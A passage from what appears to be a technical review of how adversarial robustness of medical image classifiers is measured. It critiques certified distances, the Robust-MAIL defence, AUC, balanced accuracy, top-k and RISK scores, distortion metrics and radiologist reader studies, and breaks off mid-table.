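The certified distance is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, not the largest change to any one pixel. If a model answers "pneumonia" on at least 99% of the noisy copies of a 224 × 224 greyscale chest X-ray, with noise of $\sigma = 0.5$ on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the certified distance is 0.5 × 2.33, or 1.16. Changing every pixel by one grey level covers a distance of 224/255, or 0.88, so the certificate protects against a change of about 1.3 grey levels across the whole image. Protecting against changes of up to 8/255 in every pixel would need a certified distance of 7.0. The standard deviation of the noise is also half the full pixel range, so the noise could hide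 the signs of pneumonia.

Certificates often understate robustness considerably, especially if the model wasn't trained for certification, so RobustBench reports only upper bounds. Certified accuracy doesn't solve the constant-classifier problem either, because a model that always answers "healthy" has a valid certificate for every healthy patient at any budget.

### Robust-MAIL, a random defence from 2026

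*Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis* (Dhar, Zaidi and Haghighat, 2026) proposes a defence called Robust-MAIL. It replaces some of a network's learned filters with random ones, multiplies some internal signals by random noise, and adds adversarial training. The program draws new random values between the attack and the classification.

They tested it at 4/255 on six datasets, three of which appear in the table. MIM is a version of BIM that carries over part of the direction of earlier steps.

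| Dataset | PGD | MIM | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin photographs (HAM10000) | 65.6% | 65.8% | 78.6% |
| Chest X-rays for tuberculosis | 90.5% | 86.5% | 92.3% |
| Mammograms | 54.3% | 52.3% | 70.5% |

The AutoAttack scores are higher than the PGD scores because Dhar and colleagues ran AutoAttack as a black-box test, with a different network as the surrogate. For the same reason, the AutoAttack scores are not comparable with the white-box scores on RobustBench. The lower PGD and MIM scores are the better estimates of robust accuracy.

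Robust-MAIL beat six other defences under PGD on all six datasets. On the skin and tuberculosis images, Dhar and colleagues raised the number of steps from 10 to 100 and tried budgets from 0.01 to 0.1. Robust-MAIL stayed ahead, by up to 6.7 points at 100 steps, so its lead on those two datasets does not come only from stopping the attack after ten steps.

More steps do not fix two other problems. The paper gives a step size of 10/255, more than twice the main budget of 4/255. Unless this is a misprint, every step pushes each pixel past the limit, and the program pulls it back to four levels above or below its original value. The attack never tries the values in between, and pixels can keep jumping from one limit to the other.

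The second problem is randomness. The published training algorithm draws one set of random filters before the attack starts and another before the model classifies the result. Dhar and colleagues describe the white-box tests similarly and credit the new draw with making attacks less effective. If the first set stays fixed during the attack, 100 steps may only fit the perturbation more closely to filters that the model will no longer use. Dhar and colleagues report no attack averaged over many draws. Several of the six rival defences also use randomness, so their scores may be too high as well, and by different amounts.

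Without its random parts, the network's accuracy under attack fell to 0% on skin images and 2.6% on tuberculosis X-rays. The random parts therefore account for the measured gain, but they could produce it either by making the model more robust or by making the attack fail. It is also unclear whether the network without them was adversarially trained. If it was, a score of zero would be surprising, because adversarially trained models without such random parts kept at least 57% balanced accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*.

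The scores also look less impressive when compared with a classifier that gives every image the same answer. In HAM10000, 6,705 of the 10,015 images show ordinary moles, so a program that always answered "mole" would score about 67% if the test set had the same mix. Under PGD, Robust-MAIL scored 65.6% and the six rivals scored between 48.3% and 60.8%. The mammogram task has two classes, so always choosing the more common one would score at least 50%, compared with Robust-MAIL's 52.3% under MIM. The paper's main table of attack results gives no clean accuracy for Robust-MAIL, and the 99.4% reported for skin images is for the version without the defence.

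An attack that used smaller steps and averaged over many random draws would give a tighter upper bound on robustness. Running it on Robust-MAIL and on an adversarially trained copy with fixed filters would show how much of the robustness depends on randomness.

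## AUC, balanced accuracy and scores for several diseases at once

If one class is very common in the test set, a classifier that always predicts it can have high robust accuracy however strong the attack. The same classifier does no better than chance on AUC and balanced accuracy, which is one reason medical researchers prefer those metrics.

Testers estimate AUC, the chance that a model scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, by comparing the score $s_i^+$ of each of the $n^+$ diseased images with the score $s_j^-$ of each of the $n^-$ healthy ones:

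$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n^+ n^-}\sum_{i=1}^{n^+}\sum_{j=1}^{n^-}\mathbf{1}\big[s_i^+ > s_j^-\big]$$

A tie usually counts as half, so a constant classifier, which ties on every pair, has an AUC of 0.5 however common the disease is. *AdAUC* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2022) recommends AUC over accuracy for tasks with one rare class because AUC does not depend on the class proportions.

Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers within each class, averaged over the $K$ classes. A constant classifier gets one class entirely right and the others entirely wrong, so it scores $1/K$. With two classes, balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity, the share of diseased patients the model finds, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears.

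Balanced accuracy needs a threshold or some other rule that turns scores into diagnoses, while AUC can be calculated before any hospital has chosen one. But once a model is in use with a fixed threshold, an attack can cause missed diagnoses without changing AUC.

### AUC and a fixed threshold

Suppose scores average −1 for healthy patients and +1 for diseased ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and the model reports disease when the score is above 0. The table compares three attacks that shift scores by 1.5.

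| Attack | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Lowers every score | 0.92 | 31% | 99% | 65% |
| Lowers only diseased patients' scores | 0.64 | 31% | 84% | 57% |
| Lowers diseased scores, raises healthy ones | 0.24 | 31% | 31% | 31% |

All three attacks hide the disease in the same patients, but AUC ranges from 0.92 to 0.24. An attack that lowers every score equally keeps the patients in the same order, so AUC does not change. The hospital could undo the damage by lowering its threshold by 1.5, but only if it knew about the attack and the attacker had altered every scan. AUC under attack also depends on whether the tester altered the healthy images, which papers should state.

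Xu and colleagues report both accuracy and AUC for undefended models, and the two can differ widely under the same attack.

| Model and attack | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs, no attack | 89.0% | 0.971 |
| Retinal photographs, one-step PGD at 2/255 | 19.0% | 0.715 |
| Chest X-rays, no attack | 86.5% | 0.807 |
| Chest X-rays, four-step PGD at 4/255 | 45.5% | 0.308 |
| Chest X-rays, perturbations from a second network | 39.5% | 0.748 |

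On chest X-rays, the second network's perturbations lower accuracy more than PGD does, but lower AUC far less. A likely reason is that the second network learned perturbations that shift the scores of many images in the same direction. A paper could report only the AUC loss of 0.06, although accuracy fell by 47 points.

AUC can rise while accuracy falls. In an example by Hou and colleagues, an attack lowers accuracy from 80% to 60% but raises AUC from 0.714 to 0.762. These numbers fit ten images, three in one class and seven in the other, which form 21 pairs with one image from each class. The attack puts two more images on the wrong side of the threshold, but it raises the number of correctly ordered pairs from 15 to 16. Hou and colleagues conclude that training on ordinary adversarial examples may not protect AUC, and they propose training against attacks on AUC itself.

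However, an attack can increase AUC only if it raises at least one diseased image's score or lowers at least one healthy image's score. Otherwise, it can't put a wrongly ordered pair into the right order. Against a model with a single score, a strong white-box attack that uses the correct labels tries to lower diseased scores and raise healthy ones. The example is therefore more relevant to transfer attacks, and to attacks that push images away from the model's own answer, because both can correct errors by accident.

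Altering a few images can sharply lower AUC if the disease is rare. *DRAUC* (2023) gives an example with 99 healthy images that score 0.01 and one diseased image that scores 0.99. If an attacker changes only the diseased image's score, lowering it to below 0.01, AUC falls from 1 to 0. With a threshold of 0.5, accuracy falls from 100% to 99% and balanced accuracy from 100% to 50%.

### AUC below one half

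An AUC below 0.5 means the model tends to rank patients in the wrong order. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) attacked networks that distinguish the intestinal and diffuse subtypes of gastric cancer on tissue slides. The networks classified 100 small tiles from each slide, and each patient's result was the average over their tiles. The table gives the AUC over 249 patients, averaged over five training runs, for PGD attacks with budgets of 0.00025, 0.00075 and 0.0015.

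| Network | No attack | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.782 | 0.380 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.754 | 0.731 | 0.679 | 0.595 |
| Vision transformer, adversarially trained | 0.737 | 0.724 | 0.699 | 0.657 |

At an AUC of 0.000, the undefended network ranks every patient with one subtype on the wrong side of every patient with the other, so no threshold can give a balanced accuracy above 50%. Someone who knew that every slide was altered could still separate the two subtypes perfectly by reversing the ranking. Averaging over tiles probably makes the result more extreme, because it cancels much of the random variation between tiles but not a shift that the attack causes in all of them.

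If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the largest budget is less than 0.4 of a grey level, which is too small a change for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store. So the attacker would have to change the pixel values inside the program that runs the network.

A model that has learned nothing has an AUC of 0.5, so a defence that raises AUC from below 0.5 to 0.5 has not restored any useful diagnosis. *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rao, Cao and colleagues, 2020) instead describes a poor model's AUC as approaching 0.

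Some recent results come close to this. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, attacked models that look for 15 chest conditions. Their attack has no pixel budget. It uses an image generator to redraw the X-ray and adjusts the generator's text input until the model errs. One network's AUC fell from 0.799 to 0.444, and the defences raised it again as follows:

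| Defence | AUC under the attack |
|---|---|
| None | 0.444 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 0.458 |
| JPEG compression | 0.465 |
| Adversarial training, 50% altered images | 0.494 |
| Adversarial training, 75% altered images | 0.536 |

The best defence restores 26% of the AUC lost to the attack, but the defended model has only 12% of the original advantage over guessing. Its AUC is 0.036 above that of an uninformative model, compared with 0.299 for the undefended model without an attack.

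### Averages over classes and diseases

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also tested networks on three subtypes of kidney cancer, where AUC and attack success rate (ASR) give conflicting results for the defended networks. The table gives results under PGD at the highest of the three budgets.

| Network | AUC, no attack | AUC, PGD | ASR on tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.960 | 0.429 | 50.2% |
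| Vision transformer | 0.958 | 0.827 | 14.4% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.954 | 0.932 | 6.7% |
| Vision transformer, adversarially trained | 0.938 | 0.906 | 3.8% |

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues recommend vision transformers for pathology because they are more robust. Without a defence, attack success rate and AUC both clearly support this. After adversarial training, attacks still succeed less often against the transformer, but ResNet-50 has the higher AUC with and without the attack. The success rate here is a fooling ratio counted on tiles, while AUC measures how well the network separates patients. On gastric cancer, the adversarially trained transformer has the higher AUC at the medium and high attack budgets, so which network is better also depends on the cancer.

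The kidney results use micro-averaging, which pools the scores for all three subtypes into one ranking before calculating AUC. This brings back the constant-classifier problem. Suppose 70%, 20% and 10% of patients have the three subtypes, and a model gives every patient exactly those probabilities. Its micro-averaged AUC is 0.80, although it ignores the image. Macro-averaging, which takes the mean of the AUCs for each subtype, gives 0.5. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues trained on equal numbers of tiles from each subtype, so their networks are unlikely to have learned this shortcut, but the averaging method should still be reported with any AUC that covers several classes.

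A macro-average can hide a failure on one disease. If a model has an AUC of 0.90 for each of five diseases and 0.30 for a sixth, its macro-average AUC is 0.80.

Rao and colleagues scored defences only by the average AUC over six labels on chest X-rays. They compared adversarial training with pixel deflection, a filter that replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then removes noise. At a budget of 4/255, adversarial training had an AUC of 0.807 under PGD and 0.876 without an attack, compared with 0.688 and 0.703 for the filter. Above a budget of about 0.03, or eight grey levels, a combination of the two had a higher AUC than adversarial training alone.

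But the attacks in that comparison differed in strength. For adversarial training, Rao and colleagues computed the perturbations on the defended network itself. For the filter and the combination, they used an undefended network, which makes the test a transfer attack. At 4/255, the adversarially trained network had a higher AUC under a transfer attack (0.853) than under the attack computed on itself (0.807). The combination's lead at larger budgets may therefore reflect a weaker attack.

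### Balanced accuracy under AutoAttack

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* reports balanced accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 on five collections of 32 × 32 pixel medical images. The table shows its results for adversarially trained networks. The last column rescales the score under attack so that a constant classifier gets 0% and a perfect one 100%.

| Images | No attack | AutoAttack | Constant classifier | AutoAttack, rescaled |
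|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST) | 83.7% | 73.9% | 50% | 48% |
| CT of organs (OrganSMNIST) | 73.7% | 67.9% | 9% | 65% |
| Breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST) | 74.8% | 64.8% | 50% | 30% |
| Retinal cross-sections (OctMNIST) | 72.6% | 59.0% | 25% | 45% |
| Tissue slides (PathMNIST) | 76.1% | 57.5% | 11% | 52% |

The tissue-slide network has the lowest balanced accuracy under attack, but its task has nine classes. After rescaling to account for the number of classes, it ranks second and the two-class breast network ranks last. Comparing balanced accuracies between tasks therefore requires this adjustment.

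The study also trained networks that could use only nonrobust features, patterns that help predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. For each training image, a program chose a random class, altered the image by up to 4/255 until an existing network classified it as that class, and labelled it with that class. To a person, the images would look unchanged but wrongly labelled. Networks trained only on these images still reached 59.2% balanced accuracy on the original tissue slides and 81.6% on the original chest X-rays.

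The adversarially trained networks scored 0% under AutoAttack, which is worse than a classifier that gives every image the same label, because the attack succeeded on every image of every class. The ordinarily trained networks also scored 0%, except for one that classified a single breast image correctly. Without an attack, the ordinary networks were 2 to 12 points more accurate than the adversarially trained ones. On images with artificial noise, blur and similar faults, the adversarially trained networks were better on every collection except the chest X-rays.

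Balanced accuracy does not show which class the model gets wrong. The breast collection has 156 test images, 42 of them malignant. A network that finds 15 of the 42 cancers and correctly classifies 107 of the other 114 images would score the published 64.79%, but so would one that finds 36 cancers and correctly classifies only 50 of the others. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately would remove the ambiguity.

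### Several diseases in one image

A chest X-ray can show several diseases at once, so testers must decide what counts as a correct answer. The simplest method scores each disease separately as present or absent and averages the results, but a model can score well this way without detecting anything, because most diseases are absent from most images. If there are 14 possible diseases and the average image shows one, a model that never reports a disease scores 13/14, or about 93%.

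This casts doubt on a result by Xu and colleagues, whose defence MPAdvT raised the accuracy of a 14-disease model under PGD from 45.0% to 83.9%. If accuracy counts each disease separately, a model that never reports disease could score higher. The defence also reduced the share of answers that changed under ordinary disturbances from 38.1% to 0.3%, which would also happen if the model now rarely reported disease. AUC would help settle this, but Xu and colleagues give it only for the undefended model.

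Pal and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model misses every disease that is present. Suppose an attack hides each disease with 60% probability, independently of the others. It then succeeds on 60% of images with one disease but only 22% of those with three. If missing at least one of the three counted as success, the rate would be 94%. The rule also doesn't count false alarms, which an attack can cause in large numbers. Xu and colleagues counted the pairs of diseases that their model reported together on 22,433 images. Under PGD, the number of pairs that included infiltration, a hazy area in the lung, rose from 38,000 to 210,000.

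### Top-k accuracy

Ghamizi and colleagues propose top-k accuracy for images with several diseases. It takes the $k$ diseases that the model considers most probable and measures how many of them match the correct labels:

$$\text{acc}_k(x,y) = \frac{|T_k(y) \cap T_k(M(x))|}{k}$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's list of probabilities, $y$ is the list of correct labels, and $T_k$ selects the $k$ highest entries. Averaging over all attacked images gives the k-robust accuracy. Ghamizi and colleagues argue that radiologists often disagree about the most likely disease, so a model that keeps the right diseases among its top three is still useful even if its top-ranked disease changes.

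The definition has a problem if the correct labels are only 0 or 1. An image with one disease has one label of 1 and 17 tied labels of 0, so the program must fill the other two places in the "correct" top three arbitrarily. A model that ranks the disease first but orders the rest differently may score only 33%. With 18 possible diseases, a random order scores 5.6% on average for $k=1$ and 16.7% for $k=3$.

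For their main test, Ghamizi and colleagues used 5,120 images from the NIH chest X-ray collection to attack six networks of the same design, each trained on different data. They computed the perturbations on each network in turn, using PGD with 25 steps at 1/255. The averages in the table cover perturbations from all six networks, including the target itself.

| Training data | Top-1, average | Top-1, white-box | Top-3, average | Top-3, white-box |
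|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 15.4% | 13.8% | 21.6% | 21.4% |
| PadChest | 9.3% | 8.3% | 35.2% | 34.9% |
| MIMIC | 8.2% | 8.2% | 27.3% | 27.9% |
| RSNA | 7.3% | 8.1% | 26.1% | 21.2% |
| NIH, CheXpert and PadChest combined | 2.8% | 4.8% | 35.6% | 32.1% |
| CheXpert | 1.4% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 6.3% |

The NIH model is the most robust by top-1 accuracy, but the model trained on the combined data has the highest average top-3 accuracy. Under the white-box attack alone, the PadChest model has the highest top-3 accuracy. As the attack budget grew from 0.5/255 to 4/255, top-3 accuracy fell from 34.6% to 13% while top-1 accuracy rose from 3.8% to 8.1%, a sign that the attack was too weak for the larger budgets.

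The tables don't include top-k accuracy without an attack, so readers can't tell how much of the error the attack caused. If the NIH model's top-1 accuracy on unaltered images was 16%, the attack did almost nothing, but if it was 80%, the attack removed most of the correct answers. Ghamizi and colleagues call the NIH model ten times more robust than the CheXpert model, but it may simply be better at reading NIH images. Without the baseline, readers also can't calculate a conditional ASR or separate natural error from boundary error.

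Some evidence suggests that many errors existed before the attack. White-box perturbations did little more damage than transferred ones, and sometimes less. The combined-data model had 4.8% top-1 accuracy under the white-box attack but at most 2.5% under the transfer attacks. Either the white-box attack was weak or the choice of perturbation hardly mattered.

The models' average AUC of above 0.79 cannot replace the missing baseline. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients for one disease, while top-k accuracy depends on how it ranks diseases within one patient. Suppose a model gives disease A a probability of 0.6 when it is present and 0.5 when it is absent, and gives disease B 0.2 when present and 0.1 when absent. Its AUC is 1 for both diseases, but it always ranks A first, even for a patient who has only B. This could easily happen in these tests, because the best threshold differs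 between diseases and top-k accuracy uses the raw probabilities.

The same uncertainty affects comparisons between image collections. The NIH model's top-1 accuracy under attack was 34.4% on CheXpert images and 3.3% on PadChest images. The ranking of two network designs trained on the combined data also depended on the collection. DenseNet-121 had the higher top-3 accuracy on NIH images (32.1%, compared with 22.3% for ResNet-50), but ResNet-50 had the higher accuracy on CheXpert images (30.9%, compared with 19.1%). These differences could come from the attack or from how well each network classifies each collection without an attack.

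### The RISK score

Ghamizi and colleagues also propose a score called RISK, which penalises a model for confusing diseases that rarely occur together. In the NIH labels, for example, infiltration often occurs with atelectasis, a partly collapsed lung, but rarely with pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall. They count how often each pair of diseases occurs in the same image and invert the counts, so that rare pairs get high weights. The attack then pushes the model towards diseases that rarely accompany its original first choice, $y^*$. The score adds up the model's outputs for the attacked image $\hat{x}$, multiplied by the weights $C$:

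$$\text{RISK} = \sum_j M_j(\hat{x})\, C_{j,y^*}$$

Suppose the first choice was infiltration, and the weights are 0.1 for atelectasis and 0.9 for pneumothorax. If the model outputs 0.8 for atelectasis and 0.1 for pneumothorax after the attack, those two diseases contribute 0.17 to RISK, where a lower score is better. If the two outputs are swapped, the contribution rises to 0.73.

The table gives the results of this attack on NIH images when it uses binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for yes-or-no labels. Squared error here measures how far the attack moves the model's outputs from its original predictions.

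| Training data | Top-1 | Top-3 | AUC | Squared error | RISK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 2.7% | 12.4% | 0.78 | 0.07 | **0.17** |
| CheXpert | 1.2% | 8.2% | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| PadChest | 0.2% | **16.5%** | **0.81** | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| MIMIC | 0.7% | 1.8% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| RSNA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.50 | **0.01** | 0.24 |
| Combined | **3.0%** | 11.1% | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.26 |

Four models lead on at least one of the five metrics. The PadChest model has the highest top-3 accuracy with all three loss functions that Ghamizi and colleagues tried, and the highest AUC with two of them. The combined-data model has the highest top-1 accuracy with two of the three. These results contradict the paper's statement that the NIH model is the most robust by accuracy and AUC.

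The RSNA model has the lowest squared error from its original predictions, although its top-1 and top-3 accuracy are both zero. Its outputs barely change under attack. A constant classifier would have a squared error of zero because its outputs never change. Squared error therefore has the same weakness as the fooling ratio when used to measure robustness.

Ghamizi and colleagues report that none of the existing metrics correlates with RISK. Across the six models in the table, the correlation between RISK and top-3 accuracy is only 0.02, though six models is a very small sample. The researchers calculated their own correlations on batches of images from all the models, and they report p-values below 0.001 for every pair of metrics except RISK and top-3 accuracy. Chance alone is unlikely to explain correlations with p-values that low, so some of the other metrics probably have at least a weak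 relation to RISK.

Even a complete lack of correlation would not show that RISK measures danger to patients. A model whose outputs are all close to zero has a RISK close to zero, even though it misses every disease. RISK also starts from the model's first prediction, so if the model misdiagnosed the original image, staying close to that wrong diagnosis improves the score. Two diseases may rarely occur together only because one is rare, which does not make confusing them especially harmful.

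## Whether a person would notice, and which errors do harm

RISK and the other scores described so far depend on a model's answers. They don't measure whether someone looking at the altered scan would notice the change, and most of them count a missed disease the same as a false alarm.

### What distortion measures miss

Testers commonly use three measures of how much an attack changes an image. The $L_2$ distance is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the same quantity in decibels, relative to the pixel range $M$. For an image with $n$ pixels,

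$$L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i^2}, \qquad \text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{n M^2}{L_2^2}$$

A higher PSNR means a smaller change. If an attack moves every pixel by the full budget, PSNR is 42.1 dB at a budget of 2/255, 30.1 dB at 8/255 and 18.0 dB at 32/255. PSNR also depends on how a program scales the pixels, as *M3-Score* (2026) notes. With pixels from −1 to 1, a program that sets the pixel range $M$ to 1 instead of 2 gets a value 6 dB too low, the same drop that doubling the budget would cause.

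The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images one small window at a time. If $\mu$ is the average brightness in a window, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{x\hat{x}}$ the covariance between the original and the altered window, then

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{\hat{x}} + c_1)(2\sigma_{x\hat{x}} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_{\hat{x}}^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{\hat{x}}^2 + c_2)}$$

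The first factor in the numerator and denominator compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and structure. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. The image's score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

None of these measures accounts for which pixels matter for the diagnosis. Suppose the finding in a 224 × 224 image is a white spot of 7 × 7 pixels on a black background, and someone removes it by painting it black. The $L_2$ distance is 7.0 and PSNR is 30.1 dB, almost the same as for a change of eight grey levels in every pixel. The average SSIM stays above 0.99 because only 289 of the 45,796 windows of 11 × 11 pixels overlap the spot.

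Similar failures occur with real scans. *M3-Score* cites cases from MRI, CT and X-ray imaging in which PSNR and SSIM missed local structural errors. *Agreement of Image Quality Metrics with Radiological Evaluation* (2024) reports that SSIM failed to reveal structures that MRI reconstruction programs had invented. In *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (2020), however, the finalist with the highest SSIM also got the radiologists' highest rating in 16 of 18 cases. Unlike an attacker, though, those finalists were all trying to reproduce the scan faithfully.

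Papers also disagree about how small a change must be to escape notice. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples*, which is not a medical study, cites limits of 40 dB for PSNR and 0.985 for SSIM, above which people see no difference. An attack that changes every pixel by its full budget meets the PSNR limit at 2/255 but not at 8/255. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) calls its chest X-ray perturbations invisible at a budget of 0.021, based on visual inspection. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and every pixel moves by that much, PSNR is only 33.6 dB, so either the limit is too strict for X-rays or a careful radiologist would notice the change.

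### Whether larger changes fool more models

Across their 3,500 test combinations, Curl and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much an attack distorts an image and how often it succeeds. The table gives their Pearson correlations, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

| Pair of measures | CNNs | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| ASR and SSIM | −0.17 | 0.05 |
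| ASR and PSNR | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| ASR and $L_2$ | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| SSIM and PSNR | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| SSIM and $L_2$ | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| PSNR and $L_2$ | −0.92 | −0.92 |

They conclude that attack success rate (ASR) is largely independent of how much an attack changes the image, and that this is a fundamental property of the metric.

Some of these correlations follow from the definitions. PSNR is a function of $L_2$ when all images have the same size, so the two must rank attacks in exactly opposite order, and their rank correlation is indeed −1.0. Curl and colleagues also computed the distortion values once for each surrogate and attack setting and reused them for every target, so the 3,500 combinations contain only 980 separate measurements of distortion.

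The budget largely determines the distortion, because these attacks push many pixels close to the limit. The low correlations therefore mostly reflect another of the paper's results, that ASR hardly rose with the budget. When the budget increased 16-fold, from 2/255 to 32/255, the success rate of transfer attacks on CNNs rose only from 75.5% to 79.0%. Success rates varied much more between datasets, from 52.8% on chest X-rays to 95.4% on skin lesions, and this variation would hide such a small rise in any pooled correlation.

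In the white-box tests, ASR could not rise much because it was already at least 93% for CNNs and 99% for vision transformers at every budget. Such high rates are expected for undefended networks.

The transfer results need a different explanation. The likeliest one is that the networks, which Curl and colleagues did not fine-tune on the medical tasks, misread many images before any attack, and the paper's ASR counts those errors as successes. If the attack corrects no errors, then

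$$\text{ASR}_{\text{all}} = (1 - A_{\text{clean}}) + A_{\text{clean}} \times \text{ASR}_{\text{cond}}$$

The paper gives no clean accuracy. The next table shows what the published rates would mean for three possible values.

| Clean accuracy | Conditional ASR at 2/255 | Conditional ASR at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 77% |
| 50% | 51% | 58% |
| 25% | 2% | 16% |

If clean accuracy were 90%, the budget would hardly matter and the paper's conclusion would hold. If it were 25%, the larger budget would make the attack eight times as successful, but ASR over all images would not show this clearly, because it would count the three quarters of images that the model misclassified before any attack as successes.

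The vision transformers probably had very low clean accuracy on chest X-rays, classifying almost none of them correctly before any attack. Their average ASR was 100% even for transfer attacks, and that average includes one-step attacks at the smallest budget. Attacks that weak are unlikely to fool a competent model on every image.

Curl and colleagues don't explain in the text how the networks' ImageNet outputs, which name everyday objects, became medical diagnoses. They also don't say what counts as an error on a chest X-ray showing several diseases, or whether the budgets apply before or after the program rescales pixels to between −1 and 1. They have posted their code and data, so anyone could repeat the test with a budget of zero to get the clean error rate. Subtracting that rate from the ASR would give the part due to the attacks.

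Other medical studies do find that the size of the change matters. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* reports that larger perturbations did more damage to cancer-imaging models and that detectors caught them more easily. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) tested attacks on a program that locates faint objects in CT scans of a test object. Attacks on localisation succeeded about 25% of the time with small perturbations and 42% of the time with moderate ones.

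Curl and colleagues' advice to report distortion alongside ASR is still sound. A 90% success rate is more worrying when nobody can see the change than when the noise is obvious, and ASR alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

### What radiologists notice

Testing people directly avoids the problems of distortion measures, but few researchers have done it. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) used 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women. They inserted cancerous tissue into negative mammograms and removed it from positive ones with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images while another learns to tell them from real ones. They set no limit on how much the pixels could change.

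Five breast-imaging radiologists then judged whether images were real, with "unsure" as a third option. They did not have to make a diagnosis. The study had five sessions:

1. The readers looked at 100 mammograms that they knew were real.
2. They judged another 100, all real, without knowing this.
3. They judged 436 images, half of them altered.
4. They studied 100 training examples, each showing a real image, its altered version and the difference between the two.
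5. They judged 440 new images, half of them altered.

The table compares the third and fifth sessions, before and after the training, for the higher of two image resolutions.

| Reader's experience | Altered images caught, before | Real images accepted, before | Altered images caught, after | Real images accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 94% | 30% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
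| 12 years | 35% | 100% | 51% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 94% | 70% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 61% | 27% | 65% |

Zhou and colleagues say that the training helped the four more experienced readers with little or no drawback. Their results clearly support this for only one of them, the reader with 12 years of experience. After training, the reader with 13 years caught more altered images but also called half of the real ones fake. This reader had called altered images fake 16 percentage points more often than real ones before training, and the difference fell to 14 points afterwards, so the training made the reader more suspicious but not more accurate.

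Unlike radiologists on an ordinary working day, these readers knew they were meant to look for fakes. A 2026 study that mixed real X-rays with entirely synthetic ones suggests how much this matters. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), the study showed 17 radiologists a total of 264 images, half of them synthetic. At first the radiologists only rated technical quality. When asked afterwards if they had noticed anything unusual, 41% of them (7 readers, according to ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study*, 2026) identified AI-generated images. Once they knew that some images were synthetic, they classified 75% correctly in a set made with ChatGPT and 70% in a set of chest X-rays. These rates don't carry over directly to adversarial examples, which are altered real scans rather than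 newly generated ones.

Spotting a fake is also different from reading it correctly. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the altered images fooled the diagnostic model on 69.1% of the mammograms it had first classified correctly. But if the GAN has removed a tumour, "negative" may be the right answer for the altered image, although it is wrong for the patient. A radiologist might give the same answer, but the study doesn't measure how often, because the readers never gave a diagnosis.

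In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, ten radiologists read 720 mammography exams, blurred to different degrees, and stated whether they diagnosed a malignancy in each breast. The same design with adversarial examples would answer the more useful question of whether an attack misleads people as well as the model.

Pal and colleagues argue that an attack exposes a real weakness only if the model's answer changes while a clinician's interpretation stays the same. In their assessment of generated chest X-rays, the interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images in a test for one disease, atelectasis, and for 73.8% in a test for 15 conditions.

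The second figure means that the reading changed for about a quarter of those images, so their original labels may not apply. Assuming every assessed image had fooled the model, a nominal attack success rate of 80% would fall to 59% if it included only attacks that left the clinical reading unchanged.

Both percentages are rough. The paper calls the assessment initial and refers to "the clinician" in the singular. It doesn't give the number of images or state whether the clinician saw the original and altered versions side by side. The assessment also had no control, and radiologists sometimes change their minds about an unaltered scan, so some of the 26.2% might have changed on a second reading anyway.

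The distortion measures would not have revealed the gap between the two tests. The altered images had an average SSIM of 0.908 across both tests, compared with 0.812 for PGD and 0.516 for FGSM. Pal and colleagues take this as evidence that their attack preserves the image better, but they state no budget for PGD or FGSM, and smaller budgets would have raised both scores. An SSIM of 0.908 is well below the 0.985 limit for invisible changes, although the clinician's reading almost always stayed the same in the atelectasis test.

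### Missed disease and false alarms

Even if an altered scan looks normal to everyone, the harm depends on which way the model errs. Robust accuracy combines sensitivity and specificity under attack:

$$A_{\text{rob}} = \pi\,\text{Se}_{\text{rob}} + (1-\pi)\,\text{Sp}_{\text{rob}}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of test images that show disease. Very different pairs of sensitivity and specificity can give the same total. Suppose a test set has 100 diseased and 900 healthy patients:

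| Under attack | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
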